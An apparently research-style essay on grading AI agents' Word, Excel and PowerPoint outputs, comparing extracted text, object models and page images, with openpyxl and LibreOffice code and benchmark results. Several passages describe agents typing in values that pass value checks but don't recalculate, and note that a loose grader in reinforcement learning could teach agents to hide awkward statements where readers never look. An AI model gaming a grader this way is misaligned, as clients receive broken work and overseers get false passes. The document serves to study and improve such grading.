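Most of these questions require a calculation from several cells, whereas a criterion often supplies the expected value and the grader only has to check whether the file contains it. The low scores therefore don't mean that a grader would misread more than half of all tables.

The same study's comparison of Markdown with HTML supports grading from text more strongly than its comparison of text with images does. Models were about as accurate with Markdown as with HTML, even though Markdown flattens nested headers, and Markdown used 8 to 17 per cent fewer tokens. Models apparently work out most missing headers from the surrounding cells, as a capable model would with the memo's blank heading.

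That skill can make a grader miss a fault. Suppose the agent mistakenly merges "Option A" across three columns, so that it also covers Option B's first year. A model that reads the markdown may assign each column to the option it should belong to and pass the table. In the experiments, the tables were correct and the models had to find answers in them, so a sensible guess about a header could only help.

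The text and images in these experiments were also better than what an Office file usually provides. The text was complete HTML or LaTeX, with nothing lost in conversion. The images were clean pictures of single tables, which Alonso and Lapata drew in black and white, so their results don't cover cells grouped by colour. Vision-language models can read nested headers from such pictures without special training, as *Hierarchical structure understanding in complex tables with VLLMs* (2025) found with scientific tables. But position can also mislead them. *Orthogonal Hierarchical Decomposition for Structure-Aware Table Understanding with Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a table whose layout suggests the wrong hierarchy.

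### What a better converter could keep

Supporters of extracted text can reply that most of these failures come from poor converters. A converter that opens the package has access to the shapes' coordinates, the charts' values and the merged cells, and it could write them all out. With positions included, the slide from the start of this section might begin like this:

```
[left 2.0, top 4.0]   Option A
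[left 2.0, top 6.0]   400,000
[left 18.0, top 4.0]  Option B
[left 18.0, top 5.9]  250,000
```

A model can now match each cost to its heading whatever the order of the lines. MarkItDown's chart results and Kim and colleagues' table format both support this reply. In each case, the text improved because the converter or format kept more of what was in the file.

The extra detail takes up tokens, and models may not use it well. *DesignLab* (2025), which improves slides using descriptions of them in JSON (a structured text format), reports that these descriptions already use a large part of the token budget. Its model sometimes failed to understand tables and graphs in that form. It also couldn't consider the colours in photographs, because the descriptions didn't include them.

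Overflow is a stronger objection to grading from extracted text. A converter can't extract line breaks that the file doesn't contain, so it would have to run a renderer and record the measurements, as ReDeck does. The grader would still read text, but the method would lose the speed and simplicity that make extracted text attractive. It would also depend on the renderer's fonts and line spacing, as a page image does.

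Planted faults would test the reply fairly. Researchers could copy a set of good Office files and add faults to the copies: costs under the wrong headings, labels that overflow by 1, 3 or 10 mm, headers merged over the wrong columns, and bars with the wrong values. The same model would grade every file from ordinary markdown, from markdown with coordinates and merged cells, from that fuller markdown plus a renderer's measurements, and from page images. People who open the files in Office would decide which faults a recipient would notice or care about. With 200 examples of each fault, a miss rate of 10 per cent would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The unaltered files would show how often each input leads the model to fail a good file.

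People who did not design the enriched text should choose the faults, and only after the format is final. Otherwise the converter's developers could include exactly the properties the test needs, and the test would overstate how well the text works on faults nobody expected.

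## Does the grader need the formulas behind the numbers?

A number in a spreadsheet cell may be typed in or calculated by a formula. The two look the same on the page and usually in extracted text, but only the formula's result updates when an input changes. A grader that never looks at formulas can therefore pass a budget that becomes wrong the first time the manager edits it.

### Formula, stored result, recalculated result and displayed value

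The total in budget.xlsx has a formula (=SUM(B2:B4)), a stored result (1000000) and a displayed value (1,000). A grader can also have an application recalculate the formula to get a current result.

The worksheet's XML contains the formula and the stored result, along with a number (3 in this example) that leads to the cell's format:

```xml
<c r="B5" s="3"><f>SUM(B2:B4)</f><v>1000000</v></c>
```

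An application has to compute the recalculated result and the displayed value. The stored and recalculated results normally agree, but they differ if a program has changed an input without recalculating, or if the formula depends on something that changes by itself, such as today's date.

### Typed-in totals

Suppose the agent adds up the three lines in Python and writes only the answer into the total cell:

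```xml
<c r="B5" s="3"><v>1000000</v></c>
```

The total still equals the sum of the lines, so the workbook meets the first criterion in the rubric. It fails the second, which requires the total to recalculate when someone changes a line. If the manager raises travel from 270,000 to 290,000, the total should become 1,020,000, but it stays at 1,000,000 and she approves a budget that is 20,000 short.

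| View | Total with a formula | Typed-in total |
|---|---|---|
| Page image | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Extracted text, from stored results | 1000000 | 1000000 |
| Object model | =SUM(B2:B4) | 1000000 |
| Result after travel rises to 290,000 | 1,020,000 | 1,000,000 |

Agents often type in values instead of formulas. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial modelling tasks, found this tendency in ChatGPT Pro and the Excel add-ins for Claude and ChatGPT, though most of the values were correct. In one trading simulation, Claude's web version filled the output columns of more than 1,000 rows with correct numbers and no formulas. When GPT-5.4 ran in the researchers' own framework, 24.7 per cent of the cells on its answer sheets were plain numbers.

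A program can easily check whether the total cell has a formula, but that check is too weak. The formula =420000+310000+270000 would pass, though it only adds typed-in numbers. So would =SUM(B2:B3)+270000, which updates when licences or staff change but not when travel does.

Changing the right inputs exposes both formulas. Raising only licences would not reveal that the second formula ignores travel. The grader can test all three lines at once by raising each by a different amount, such as 1,000 for licences, 20,000 for staff and 300,000 for travel. The total should then rise by 321,000. If it rises by only 21,000, the formula leaves out travel.

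Clients sometimes want typed-in numbers. *Skill Transfer* (2026) adapts instructions written for strong agents so that weaker ones can use them. Under its spreadsheet rule, the agent must write formulas if the workbook should update when its source cells change, but may type in results if the prompt explicitly asks for static values. A grader needs the same exception, or it will fail an agent that followed instructions.

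### Number formats

The budget's cells use the format code `#,##0,`. The final comma makes Excel display the value divided by a thousand, so 1000000 appears as 1,000, but the cell's value doesn't change.

This can cause a false fail if the grader gets stored results as text. The sheet's heading reads "Amounts in thousands", and the extracted text puts 1000000 below it. A grader that takes the heading literally multiplies that by a thousand and concludes that the total is one billion. The memo gives the total as 1,000,000, so the grader decides that the two totals don't match and fails that criterion. It would also fail a criterion that the sheet should show amounts in thousands, although the manager does see them in thousands.

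An agent might also make the opposite error, entering the lines as 420, 310 and 270 to match the heading but leaving the number format in place. The stored results look sensible under the heading, so a grader that reads them may pass the sheet. But Excel divides by a thousand again and displays the three lines as 0, with a total of 1.

Rounding in displayed values can hide small differences. If a sheet shows figures in thousands and the agent types in a total of 1,000,400, the sheet displays 1,000. Rounding can also make a correct sheet look wrong. Three lines of 333,400 each appear as 333, and their total of 1,000,200 appears as 1,000. A grader that adds the visible figures gets 999 and may report an error.

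When a number doesn't fit its column, Excel displays a row of hash signs but keeps the stored result intact. Yen and colleagues found that Claude's web version often made columns very narrow. A grader would need the displayed values to detect any numbers that had turned into hash signs.

The best remedy is to give the grader the result, the format and the displayed value together, and to specify in each criterion which one to use, such as the result for checking arithmetic or the displayed value for checking what the manager sees. A program can work out most displayed values by applying the format code, and LibreOffice can also export a sheet as text with cell contents as displayed.

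### Reading formulas and stored results

openpyxl has a setting called `data_only`. When it is off, which is the default, the library returns formulas. When it is on, the library returns the value stored the last time Excel read the sheet. openpyxl doesn't calculate anything itself, so it has no result to store when an agent uses it to write a formula.

| Total cell | Default setting | `data_only=True` |
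|---|---|---|
| Formula, saved by Excel | =SUM(B2:B4) | 1000000 |
| Formula, written with openpyxl | =SUM(B2:B4) | None |
| Typed-in number | 1000000 | 1000000 |

A grader that reads only stored results gets the last two rows wrong. It fails the better workbook, because the cell with the correct formula has no stored result, and passes the worse one, because the typed-in total is the right number. In reinforcement learning, this would teach the agent to stop writing formulas.

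Editing an existing workbook can cause the same problem. *Formulas are becoming blank*, a report on openpyxl's issue tracker, describes a user who changed two cells on one sheet and saved the workbook under a new name. Pandas then read the formulas on another sheet as NaN, its marker for a missing value, although it had read them correctly in the original file. An agent that corrects one figure with openpyxl can therefore remove stored results from sheets it didn't edit. MarkItDown reads workbooks through pandas, so a grader that uses its markdown may find NaN where Excel would show the total.

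openpyxl also can't return a cell's formula and its stored result at the same time. Letzler, in *please support access to the precomputed value and the formula simultaneously*, asked for this feature because he needed the results to choose suitable number formats for formula cells. He considered opening two copies of the file and using them together, but thought that this would mean rebuilding much of openpyxl, so he left formulas out of his project. He also warned that a sheet loses its formulas when openpyxl loads it with `data_only` on. If a grader saves that version and then changes an input, no total will move, and every correct workbook will fail the test.

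### Recalculating the workbook

An application can fill in the missing results, but it doesn't always recalculate when it opens a file. LibreOffice has a setting for recalculating Excel files on loading, and when this is off, it can use the stored results when it converts a workbook to PDF. A grading script might edit the travel figure directly in the XML and leave the old total beside its formula. LibreOffice could then print 1,000 instead of 1,020, and the grader would wrongly conclude that the total doesn't update. The script should force a full recalculation or delete the stored results first.

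LibreOffice may also fail on formulas that work in Excel. Financial models often contain deliberate circular references, such as when interest depends on debt, debt depends on cash, and cash depends on interest. Excel can solve such a loop by repeating the calculation until the numbers settle. When Claude's web version used LibreOffice on one of these models, Yen and colleagues counted 1,044 #VALUE! errors among 1,782 formulas. They say LibreOffice doesn't support Excel's method, but LibreOffice does have its own setting for repeated calculation, so the cause may have been partly how the agent's tools ran it. In the researchers' own framework, recalculating workbooks with more than 1,400 formulas sometimes took longer than the 90-second limit and corrupted later formulas.

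These failures happened while agents were building workbooks, but they could also occur when a grader recalculates in LibreOffice. The grader should record a timeout as a failure of the grading system, not as a defect in the file.

Recalculation can also expose real defects. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) found files whose formulas turned into #NAME? errors when recalculated. Excel shows this error when it doesn't recognise a name in a formula, such as a misspelt function. But a grader's application can also show it if it lacks a function that the client's version of Excel has.

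The safest way to recalculate a workbook is in the client's own application. *SheetAlign* (2026), which trains agents to edit spreadsheets, recalculates their final workbooks in Excel on Windows before comparing them with reference files. A workbook passes only if every target cell matches. The comparison rounds numbers to two decimal places, which is harmless for budget lines but can hide differences between percentages. Excel stores 6.6 per cent as 0.066 and 7.4 per cent as 0.074, and both round to 0.07, so the comparison would treat them as equal.

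### A safe order of checks

A grader can avoid most of these traps by working in this order:

1. Keep the submitted file unchanged and run each test on a copy.
2. Read the formulas, and note any cell that should have one but contains a constant.
3. Read the stored results from a separate load of the file. Treat an empty result as "not calculated", not as zero.
4. Recalculate a copy, look for errors and compare the new results with any stored ones.
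5. Change the inputs in a new copy, recalculate it, and compare the outputs with values calculated outside the workbook.
6. Return to the submitted file for displayed values and page images.

This code carries out the fifth step on the budget, using the three different increases:

```python
import subprocess
from openpyxl import load_workbook

book = load_workbook("budget.xlsx")
sheet = book.active
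sheet["B2"], sheet["B3"], sheet["B4"] = 421000, 330000, 570000
book.save("changed.xlsx")

subprocess.run(["soffice", "--headless", "--convert-to", "xlsx",
                "--outdir", "recalculated", "changed.xlsx"], check=True)

after = load_workbook("recalculated/changed.xlsx", data_only=True)
passed = after.active["B5"].value == 1321000
```

The correct workbook gives 1,321,000 and passes. The typed-in total stays at 1,000,000, and =SUM(B2:B3)+270000 gives 1,021,000. openpyxl drops stored results when it saves a file, so LibreOffice has no old total to reuse. However, openpyxl can also lose drawn shapes when it saves, so the grader shouldn't use this copy to judge appearance.

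The code needs the location of the inputs, which is easy to supply when every agent fills in the same template. When agents design their own workbooks, a language model has to find the travel figure first, and it may change the wrong cell. If the total then stays the same, the grader should confirm that it changed a real input before failing the file.

A grader that reads formulas still has to check their results. *DUET* (2026), which improves an agent and its grader together, produced written instructions for grading Excel tasks. Under these instructions, the grader should check both a formula's text and its stored or evaluated result, and fail a formula that looks right but gives wrong values. It should also calculate the expected answer itself where it can, and not infer a sheet's appearance from its formulas.

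### SpreadsheetBench

Most early benchmarks compared cell values. The original *SpreadsheetBench* (2024) has 912 instructions. According to Poeltl and colleagues, these come from questions on Excel forums, and the benchmark grades the resulting cell values. It has 2,729 test cases, about three per instruction, and its scoring follows the style of an online judge, a programming site that runs each submitted program on several inputs. The models tested scored between 0.05 and 23.65 per cent.

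Using several test cases makes it harder to pass with an answer that fits only one set of data. This resembles the input-change test, but it tests the agent's method more than the workbook. A program could calculate the right total for each case and write it as a plain number. The values would all match, but the totals wouldn't update when the client changed an input.

*SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* (2026) has 321 business tasks, with an average of about 12 worksheets and 594 cells to change. Finance professionals made a complete workbook for each task, then removed parts of it, planted errors in it or asked for a chart. The benchmark grades most tasks with two scores:

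- Modification is the share of target cells whose computed values match the reference workbook.
- Accuracy is the share of tasks in which every cell matches, including those the agent should have left alone.

Charts and pivot summaries go to a vision-language model, which marks criteria such as "The X-axis starts at $15.00". Claude Opus 4.6 had the best results of the eight models:

| Task type | Tasks | Modification | Accuracy |
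|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in templates | 97 | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Financial modelling | 100 | 89.7% | 34.0% |
| Debugging | 100 | 50.4% | 12.0% |
| Visualisation | 24 | – | 62.5% of rubric criteria met |
| Overall | 321 | 77.2% | 34.89% |

The gap between the two scores is large because a single wrong cell fails a task, and errors spread through formulas. In one debugging task, Claude fixed two of three double-counting errors. It got about 90 per cent of the target cells right but didn't pass.

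When a bad formula gives a wrong answer, the grader can catch it by comparing values, without reading the formula. In a model of Procter & Gamble, Claude included short-term borrowing in the debt-to-equity ratio, which the reference left out, so one cell came to 0.4591 instead of 0.2265.

Comparing values works less well when the formula is bad but the value is right. One of the benchmark's ten planted error types is a constant inside a formula that should refer to an input cell. If a tax formula contains 0.25 and the tax-rate cell also holds 0.25, replacing the constant with the cell's address doesn't change any value, so an agent that left the fault alone would still match the reference values. This may be rare in the benchmark. No model got more than 39.5 per cent of the target cells right for this error type, so most of the planted constants probably did change the results.

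In another debugging task, Claude had to correct font colours that distinguish inputs from formulas. It didn't fix the required colours, changed one value from −0.3 to 0.3, and scored zero for modification. The paper defines this score by computed values, and cells with only the wrong colour would have matched on value, so the grader apparently compared colours in this task too.

The visual grading agreed fairly well with finance professionals, who checked 806 verdicts on Claude's charts. The benchmark's judge, GLM-4.6V, agreed with them 90.9 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of three models agreed 94.5 per cent of the time. The choice of judge affected the chart scores more than you would expect from these agreement rates, since GPT-5.5 gave the same charts an average of 71.1 per cent instead of 62.5. Because there are only 24 chart tasks, using GPT-5.5's score would raise Claude's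 overall accuracy only from 34.9 to about 35.5 per cent.

### MBABench

Yen and colleagues grade formulas directly. Their tasks come from modelling competitions and training courses, and many require a complete workbook. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads structured representations of the submitted workbook and a reference solution, then marks each criterion pass or fail. The criteria fall into three groups: Accuracy, which covers results and completeness; Formula, which covers matters such as typed-in values and error handling; and Format, which covers presentation.

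The judge detected that the trading simulation had no formulas, but a comparison of values would have passed it. In another workbook, the agent had to add up four quarters of earnings but used a range that was off by one quarter. The quarterly figures were so similar that the final answer was still right, but the judge detected the faulty range.

Experts checked 408 of its verdicts and agreed with 92 per cent. The paper shows these verdicts one by one, so it is possible to count the errors in each group:

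| Group | Verdicts | Judge's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96 | 4 | 4.2% |
| Formula | 120 | 6 | 5.0% |
| Format | 192 | 24 | 12.5% |

The judge was more than twice as likely to be wrong about format as about formulas. One would expect this from a structured representation, which can contain every formula but doesn't show how the sheet looks. Experts may also find format harder to judge, so the lack of an image may not explain the whole difference.

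Yen and colleagues also planted faults in correct workbooks. The judge found typed-in values in all five workbooks that contained them, but missed both cases of wrong absolute references. An absolute reference, such as $B$1, keeps pointing to the same cell when the formula is copied, whereas B1 shifts. A missing dollar sign may do no harm until then, so the input-change test might not find it either. A grader could test for this fault by copying the formula to the next row and checking the result.

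The strongest agents did well on easy tasks, where Claude Code scored 92.4 out of 100. Codex had the best score on medium-hard tasks, 72.6.

### MBABench-2.0

The successor has 101 new tasks and 129 criteria. Fixed rules grade 20 of the criteria, including whether the final answers are correct. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol grades the other 109. To pass, a workbook must have every final answer right, and its other violations must stay within a small allowance. The best agent, Codex with GPT-6 Astra, passed 16 per cent of the tasks.

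One task shows how much a grader can miss by checking only values. It requires a daily financial model of a company over ten years and answers to 130 questions about the results. Only Claude Cowork with Fable 5.1 answered all 130 correctly. It still failed the task, because it had hardcoded the dates and the ten-year horizon, and its spreadsheet broke when key inputs changed substantially.

A grader can't rely on a workbook's own checks either. Poeltl and colleagues found dozens of workbooks with a summary cell that could show "OK" while some of the checks behind it were broken. In one, the cell counted only checks that showed "FAIL", so it left out a check that had crashed with a #VALUE! error.

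To test the judge, experts graded 12 submissions, and this produced 1,152 verdicts to compare. The judge was right on 96.4 per cent. Its false-fail rate was 1.8 per cent and its false-pass rate was 11.1 per cent, so it missed about one real violation in nine. The false-pass rate was lower, at 3.4 per cent, on examples the researchers made for the test, possibly because planted faults are easier to find than the ones agents produce.

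Even the low false-fail rate would be a problem without the allowance for violations. If the judge makes independent errors at a rate of 1.82 per cent, the chance that a perfect workbook gets through all 109 judged criteria without a false fail is

(1 − 0.0182)<sup>109</sup> ≈ 0.135.

A rule with no tolerance would therefore reject about 86 per cent of perfect workbooks. Poeltl and colleagues calculate that with the allowance, a perfect workbook passes 94.6 per cent of the time. The allowance also lets through some workbooks with real faults, so the researchers advise treating the pass rate as an upper limit.

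### Do people find more errors when they can see the formulas?

In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996), 113 MBA students searched for eight errors in spreadsheets. Students who could refer to the formulas did no better than those who had only the final numbers. Students with printed spreadsheets caught more errors than those who worked only on screen, though they took longer.

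The researchers also tried a printed layout designed to help students find errors. It didn't help them find errors, but it seemed to make them wrongly report fewer correct items as errors. In grading terms, it may have reduced false fails without reducing false passes.

Chan notes in *Spreadsheet Visualization Effects* that errors remain hard to detect even when Excel displays every formula in place of its result. Chan also cites a 1987 study by Brown and Gould in which nine experienced users each made at least one error while building spreadsheets. Most of the errors involved formulas.

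A grader can still need the formulas despite these results. The students had to search a whole spreadsheet for unknown faults, and a person scanning dozens of formulas can easily miss one. Rubric items are usually narrower, such as whether the total recalculates, which a grader can't tell from the displayed numbers alone. A program can check the relevant cell the same way in every submission.

The experiment is more relevant to a model that receives every formula and a general instruction to find mistakes. The agents in the debugging tasks of *SpreadsheetBench 2* similarly had a tool that showed formulas and results, but they weren't told where the errors were. The best model fully repaired only 12 per cent of the workbooks.

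## Does text outside the main body count? Footnotes, headers, notes and tracked changes

The budget memo says only in a footnote that its total excludes tax, and a few lines of ordinary code are enough to lose that footnote and cause a false fail:

```python
from docx import Document

memo = Document("memo.docx")
print("\n".join(p.text for p in memo.paragraphs))
```

If the memo also lists the three budget lines in a table, the script prints this:

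```
Budget for next year
The total for next year is 1,000,000.
```

The extracted text is missing the footnote and the whole table. The python-docx page *Source code for docx.document* shows that the library takes its paragraph list from the document's body and keeps tables in a separate list. Neither list includes the contents of footnotes.xml.

In the Stack Overflow thread *how to extract text from an existing docx file using python docx*, one answer suggests a loop like the one above. A user pointed out in 2018 that the loop misses text in tables, headers, footers and footnotes.

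### Reading the missing parts

Tables are easy to recover. According to python-docx's *Document objects*, `iter_inner_content()` returns paragraphs and tables in document order. A table nested inside another table's cell still needs extra code, as does a text box, whose paragraphs sit deep inside a drawing.

Footnotes take more work. In August 2025, users on GitHub were still asking python-docx's maintainer to merge a contributor's footnote support into the library. One of them had tested it and found that it worked, though adding 2,200 footnotes to a 1,200-page file took about seven minutes. Without that support, a grader can follow the relationship to the footnotes part and read its XML:

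```python
from docx.opc.constants import RELATIONSHIP_TYPE as RT
from lxml import etree

notes = memo.part.part_related_by(RT.FOOTNOTES)
text = "".join(etree.fromstring(notes.blob).itertext())
passed = "Excludes tax" in text
```

The third-last line raises an error if the memo has no footnotes part, so a real script has to handle that case. The check can also pass a memo that should fail. If the agent deletes the reference mark but leaves the note in footnotes.xml, Word doesn't display the note, but the script still finds its text. To catch this, the script also has to look for the matching mark in the body.

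Headers and footers belong to sections, which are stretches of a document with their own page settings. python-docx's *Working with Headers and Footers* explains that a section without its own header displays the one from the section before. The library follows this inheritance automatically, but reading `header.paragraphs` can add an empty header definition to a document that had none. The file itself changes only if the script saves it. If a grader needs to know whether the agent created a header, it should check `is_linked_to_previous` before reading the paragraphs.

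Converters that do read headers may still lose some of their content. Letterheads often use a table to put a logo on one side and an address on the other. Unstructured, an open-source converter, used to collect only the paragraphs from headers and footers and drop the tables, according to its developers' *fix(docx): tables in header/footer dropped (#2135)*. They have since corrected this, but a grader using an older version would report that such a letterhead has no address.

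Word keeps comments in their own part too, comments.xml, and puts only markers in the body to show which words each comment refers to. python-docx could not read comments until version 1.2.0, which Debian's *Release History* dates to 16 June 2025. According to the library's design notes, *Comments*, this first version of comment support doesn't handle replies or show whether a comment is marked as resolved. Word stores that status in another part, commentsExtended.xml. If the manager asks the agent to resolve her comments, a grader that uses only python-docx can read them but can't tell whether the agent marked them as resolved.

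### Tracked changes

When Word tracks changes, it keeps the old text and the new text in the same file, each with a revision mark. Say the memo first gave the total as 950,000 and the agent corrected it with tracking on. The sentence in document.xml then looks roughly like this:

```xml
<w:r><w:t>The total for next year is </w:t></w:r>
<w:del><w:r><w:delText>950,000</w:delText></w:r></w:del>
<w:ins><w:r><w:t>1,000,000</w:t></w:r></w:ins>
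<w:r><w:t>.</w:t></w:r>
```

A grader can get four different sentences from this markup, depending on the tool and its settings:

```
python-docx:               The total for next year is .
Pandoc, changes accepted:  The total for next year is 1,000,000.
Pandoc, changes rejected:  The total for next year is 950,000.
Pandoc, all changes:       The total for next year is [950,000]{.deletion}[1,000,000]{.insertion}.
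```

(Pandoc's full output also gives the author and date of each change.)

python-docx collects only the runs directly inside the paragraph and its hyperlinks, so it skips both numbers. If the agent inserts a whole paragraph or table inside a revision mark, the library leaves it out of its lists altogether. A grader that relies on those lists would fail the memo for not quoting the workbook's total, and the agent would lose points for tracking an edit that it could have made silently.

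Pandoc accepts changes by default, which gives the right number here. The default hides the fact that the memo still contains the old one.

### What each view shows by default

The table covers common tools. For page images, it assumes that LibreOffice makes the PDF.

| Content | Extracted text | Object model | Page image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footnotes | Pandoc includes them | Not in python-docx's lists; read the footnotes part | Shown |
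| Headers and footers | Pandoc leaves them out; Tika has a setting | `section.header` and `section.footer` in python-docx | Shown |
| Comments | Pandoc leaves them out; `--track-changes=all` adds them | `document.comments` in python-docx | Wording left out; `ExportNotesInMargin` prints it |
| Tracked changes | Pandoc accepts them; `--track-changes=all` keeps old and new text | Not in python-docx's text; read the XML | Usually shown as coloured markup |
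| Speaker notes | MarkItDown and Tika include them | `slide.notes_slide` in python-pptx | Left out; `ExportNotesPages` adds pages with notes |
| Alternative text for pictures | Pandoc includes it | Read the `descr` attribute in the XML | Never shown |
| Hidden sheets | MarkItDown includes them without saying that they are hidden | openpyxl includes them; `sheet.sheet_state` gives their status | Left out; unhide them in a copy |

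No column is complete, and the gaps don't follow a simple rule. Pandoc keeps footnotes but drops headers, although both print on the page. MarkItDown keeps hidden sheets, which most recipients never see.

The LibreOffice settings go into the conversion command. This one prints comments in the margin:

```
soffice --headless --convert-to \
  'pdf:writer_pdf_Export:{"ExportNotesInMargin":{"type":"boolean","value":"true"}}' \
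  memo.docx
```

Making room for comments shrinks the page in the image, so a grader should judge layout and small print from a separate image without comments.

An operator should test the exact tools and versions that the grader uses. A simple test is to make one file per format with a different nonsense word in each location, such as a footnote, the header and a deleted phrase. Searching the converter's output for those words shows which locations reach the grader. For page images, the operator can look for the words on the pages.

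### The Office Comprehension Benchmark

Shaik and colleagues measured how well three chat products find content in different parts of Office files. Their File Fidelity test has 240 files, 1,305 assertions and 902 questions, of which 383 are about Word files, 281 about Excel and 238 about PowerPoint. The researchers submitted the files through the products' public websites between 2 April and 18 May 2026. Three language models then voted on whether each answer contained the required claims.

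On Word files, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91.5 per cent, GPT-5.5 Thinking 68.7 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 55.3 per cent. The differences came mostly from content other than body text and tables:

| Element in Word | Questions | GPT-5.5 Thinking | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body text | 62 | 100% | 96% |
| Tables | 143 | 96% | 90% |
| Comments | 11 | 75% | 8% |
| Footers | 13 | 36% | 0% |
| Headers | 11 | 17% | 8% |
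| Hyperlinks | 18 | 6% | 11% |
| Document properties, such as author | 17 | 6% | 0% |

Claude got every question right on body text, comments and hyperlinks, and scored above 80 per cent on footnotes, footers and text boxes. GPT-5.5 scored 89 per cent on footnotes but only 27 per cent on text boxes.

A model that reads body text perfectly should be able to read a header, which is usually a few plain words. The most likely explanation for GPT-5.5's 17 per cent is that the product's file conversion often dropped the header before passing the text to the model. The benchmark can't confirm this because it tests the converter and the model together. Document length may also have contributed, since GPT-5.5's accuracy on Word files fell from 83 per cent for documents of up to ten pages to 39 per cent for those over thirty.

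The smaller categories give only a rough idea of accuracy. A score of 17 per cent on headers would mean two correct assertions out of twelve, and with so few, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 45 per cent, still far below the score for body text. The PowerPoint figures are even less reliable, since Gemini's zero on speaker notes comes from five questions and only two questions cover hidden slides. In Excel, hidden sheets fall within a category of nine questions about worksheets, on which all three products scored at least 88 per cent. Tracked changes and alternative text have no category of their own, so the benchmark provides little evidence on two of the hardest cases for a grader.

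The overall Word score also depends on the mix of questions. Of the 383 questions, 60 are about footnotes, headers, footers, comments and text boxes. The researchers asked for more questions about rare elements and limited those about fonts, so the mix doesn't reflect how often a rubric would need each element.

These results come from products that answer questions, and grading could be easier or harder. Many of the Word questions had to refer to an identifiable element, so a question about a header would normally point the product to it. A criterion such as "the memo states that the figure excludes tax" doesn't indicate that the statement is in a footnote. On the other hand, a grader's operator can choose and configure the converter, which someone using a chat website can't do. Newer models have also appeared since the test, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which run the agents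 that Singh and colleagues evaluated. But if a product's converter drops headers, replacing the model alone won't restore them.

Human annotators also missed things, scoring 78.6 per cent on the Word questions, 68.3 per cent on PowerPoint and 45.9 per cent on Excel. They knew Office well but weren't specialists in the documents' subjects. Only one person answered each question, so these figures are approximate. They are still a reason to doubt that a recipient will find something just because the application can display it.

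### Visible content or all content

A grader that receives everything in a file still has to decide which text counts. One position is that it should grade what the recipient sees on opening the file. Suppose a manager needs to know that a figure excludes tax and asks for a memo that says so. If the agent puts those words only in the alternative text of a logo, she will probably never read them. Pandoc would still include them in the extracted text, and a grader that searches that text would pass the memo. In reinforcement learning, an agent could learn to keep awkward statements from spoiling the page by putting them where nobody will read them.

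The other position is that this text counts because the client receives the whole file, including what she doesn't notice at first. She may forward it, edit it or give it to software that reads every part. A budget workbook with individual salaries on a hidden sheet looks fine on screen, but anyone who gets the file can unhide the sheet. A memo to a customer may contain tracked deletions that reveal an earlier price.

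What recipients see also depends on who they are and how they view the file. Word can show tracked changes in full, reduce them to a line in the margin or hide them, and the recipient's settings may differ from the agent's. According to python-docx's notes on comments, a table inside a comment appears in Word's reviewing pane but not in the comment sidebar. A presenter sees speaker notes that the audience doesn't. Alternative text may be the only version of a chart available to a blind recipient who uses a screen reader, and a grader that looks only at page images would miss it.

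A rubric can resolve much of the disagreement by separating what the file must contain from what it must not. When a criterion requires information, the grader should count only places where the intended reader will see it. The memo's footnote qualifies because it prints at the bottom of the page, but a comment saying "excludes tax" doesn't. When a criterion forbids something, the grader should search the entire package. A file can wrongly pass if the grader counts required words that the reader won't see or misses forbidden ones by searching only part of the package.

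Leftover drafting comments are an example of the second kind. The design notes for python-docx include a sample in which a comment on a placeholder reads "The AI model will replace this placeholder with a summary". An agent may write the summary but leave the comment in the file, and the client would then see a note about an AI model beside the first paragraph of the finished report. Pandoc's default text and LibreOffice's default pages both omit the comment's wording, so a grader that uses either would miss it.

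When a request says where text should go, the grader should look there. If the manager asks for speaker notes, text on the slide doesn't meet the request. If she asks for alternative text on every chart, the grader has to read the XML, or extracted text that includes the alternative text, and judge whether each description gives the chart's main point. A program can confirm that the attribute isn't empty, but it would also accept a useless description such as "chart1.png".

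A legal redline needs the visible and the hidden text together. A lawyer asks an agent to raise the liability cap in a contract and to track the edit, so that the other side can see what changed. If the grader accepts all changes before reading, a proper redline looks the same as a contract in which the agent simply typed over the old figure. Pandoc can produce the two versions that the grader needs:

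```
pandoc --track-changes=reject contract.docx -t plain -o before.txt
pandoc --track-changes=accept contract.docx -t plain -o after.txt
```

The first file, with the tracked changes rejected, should match the text of the original contract, and the second, with them accepted, should match it except for the new cap. An untracked edit shows up in the first comparison, because rejecting the changes doesn't undo it. The comparison covers only what Pandoc extracts, so an edit to a header would need a separate check.

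An agent can pass both comparisons and still produce a useless redline. If it marks the entire contract as deleted and then inserts a complete new copy, rejecting the changes restores the original and accepting them gives the right final text, but the other side's lawyer can't see which words changed. The grader therefore also has to measure how much text the revision marks cover, which should be only a few words when one figure changes.

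## Does combining the views give better grades?

The table shows whether a grader could detect various faults in the budget submission from each view, using common tools at their default settings. "Partly visible" means the evidence is incomplete or the grader has to estimate.

| Defect | Extracted text | Object model | Page image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo and workbook give different totals | Visible | Visible | Visible |
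| Total typed in, not calculated | Hidden | Visible | Hidden |
| Memo's title enlarged by hand, with no heading style | Partly visible | Visible | Hidden |
| Drafting comment left in the memo | Hidden | Visible | Hidden |
| Salaries on a hidden sheet | Partly visible | Visible | Hidden |
| "Excludes tax" only in a logo's alternative text | Partly visible | Visible | Visible |
| Budget lines displayed as 0 | Hidden | Partly visible | Visible |
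| Costs under the wrong options | Partly visible | Partly visible | Visible |
| Label that spills out of its box | Hidden | Partly visible | Visible |

The object model and the page image together make all nine defects fully visible. Extracted text reveals no additional defects, though using it to find the first of the nine takes little effort.

This is what a perfect grader could detect. A real grader has to look in the right view and read it correctly, and each extra view gives it more to misread.

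### The MKA grader

Singh and colleagues built a grader for their MKA benchmark that can use all three views. The grader is an agent running on GPT-6 Luna that can run code on the submitted files, render their pages and look at the images. It has no web access and doesn't receive the task's input files, because each criterion states the value or property to check. The agent judges all of a rubric's criteria, 71 on average, in one session. For each criterion it writes a justification, gives a verdict and lists the files it used.

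In the grader's prompt, the researchers recommend starting from rendered pages in most cases. They say parsing libraries often miss things a person would see, such as computed cell values and theme colours, which commonly causes false fails. They recommend code for checking styles, metadata and exact formulas.

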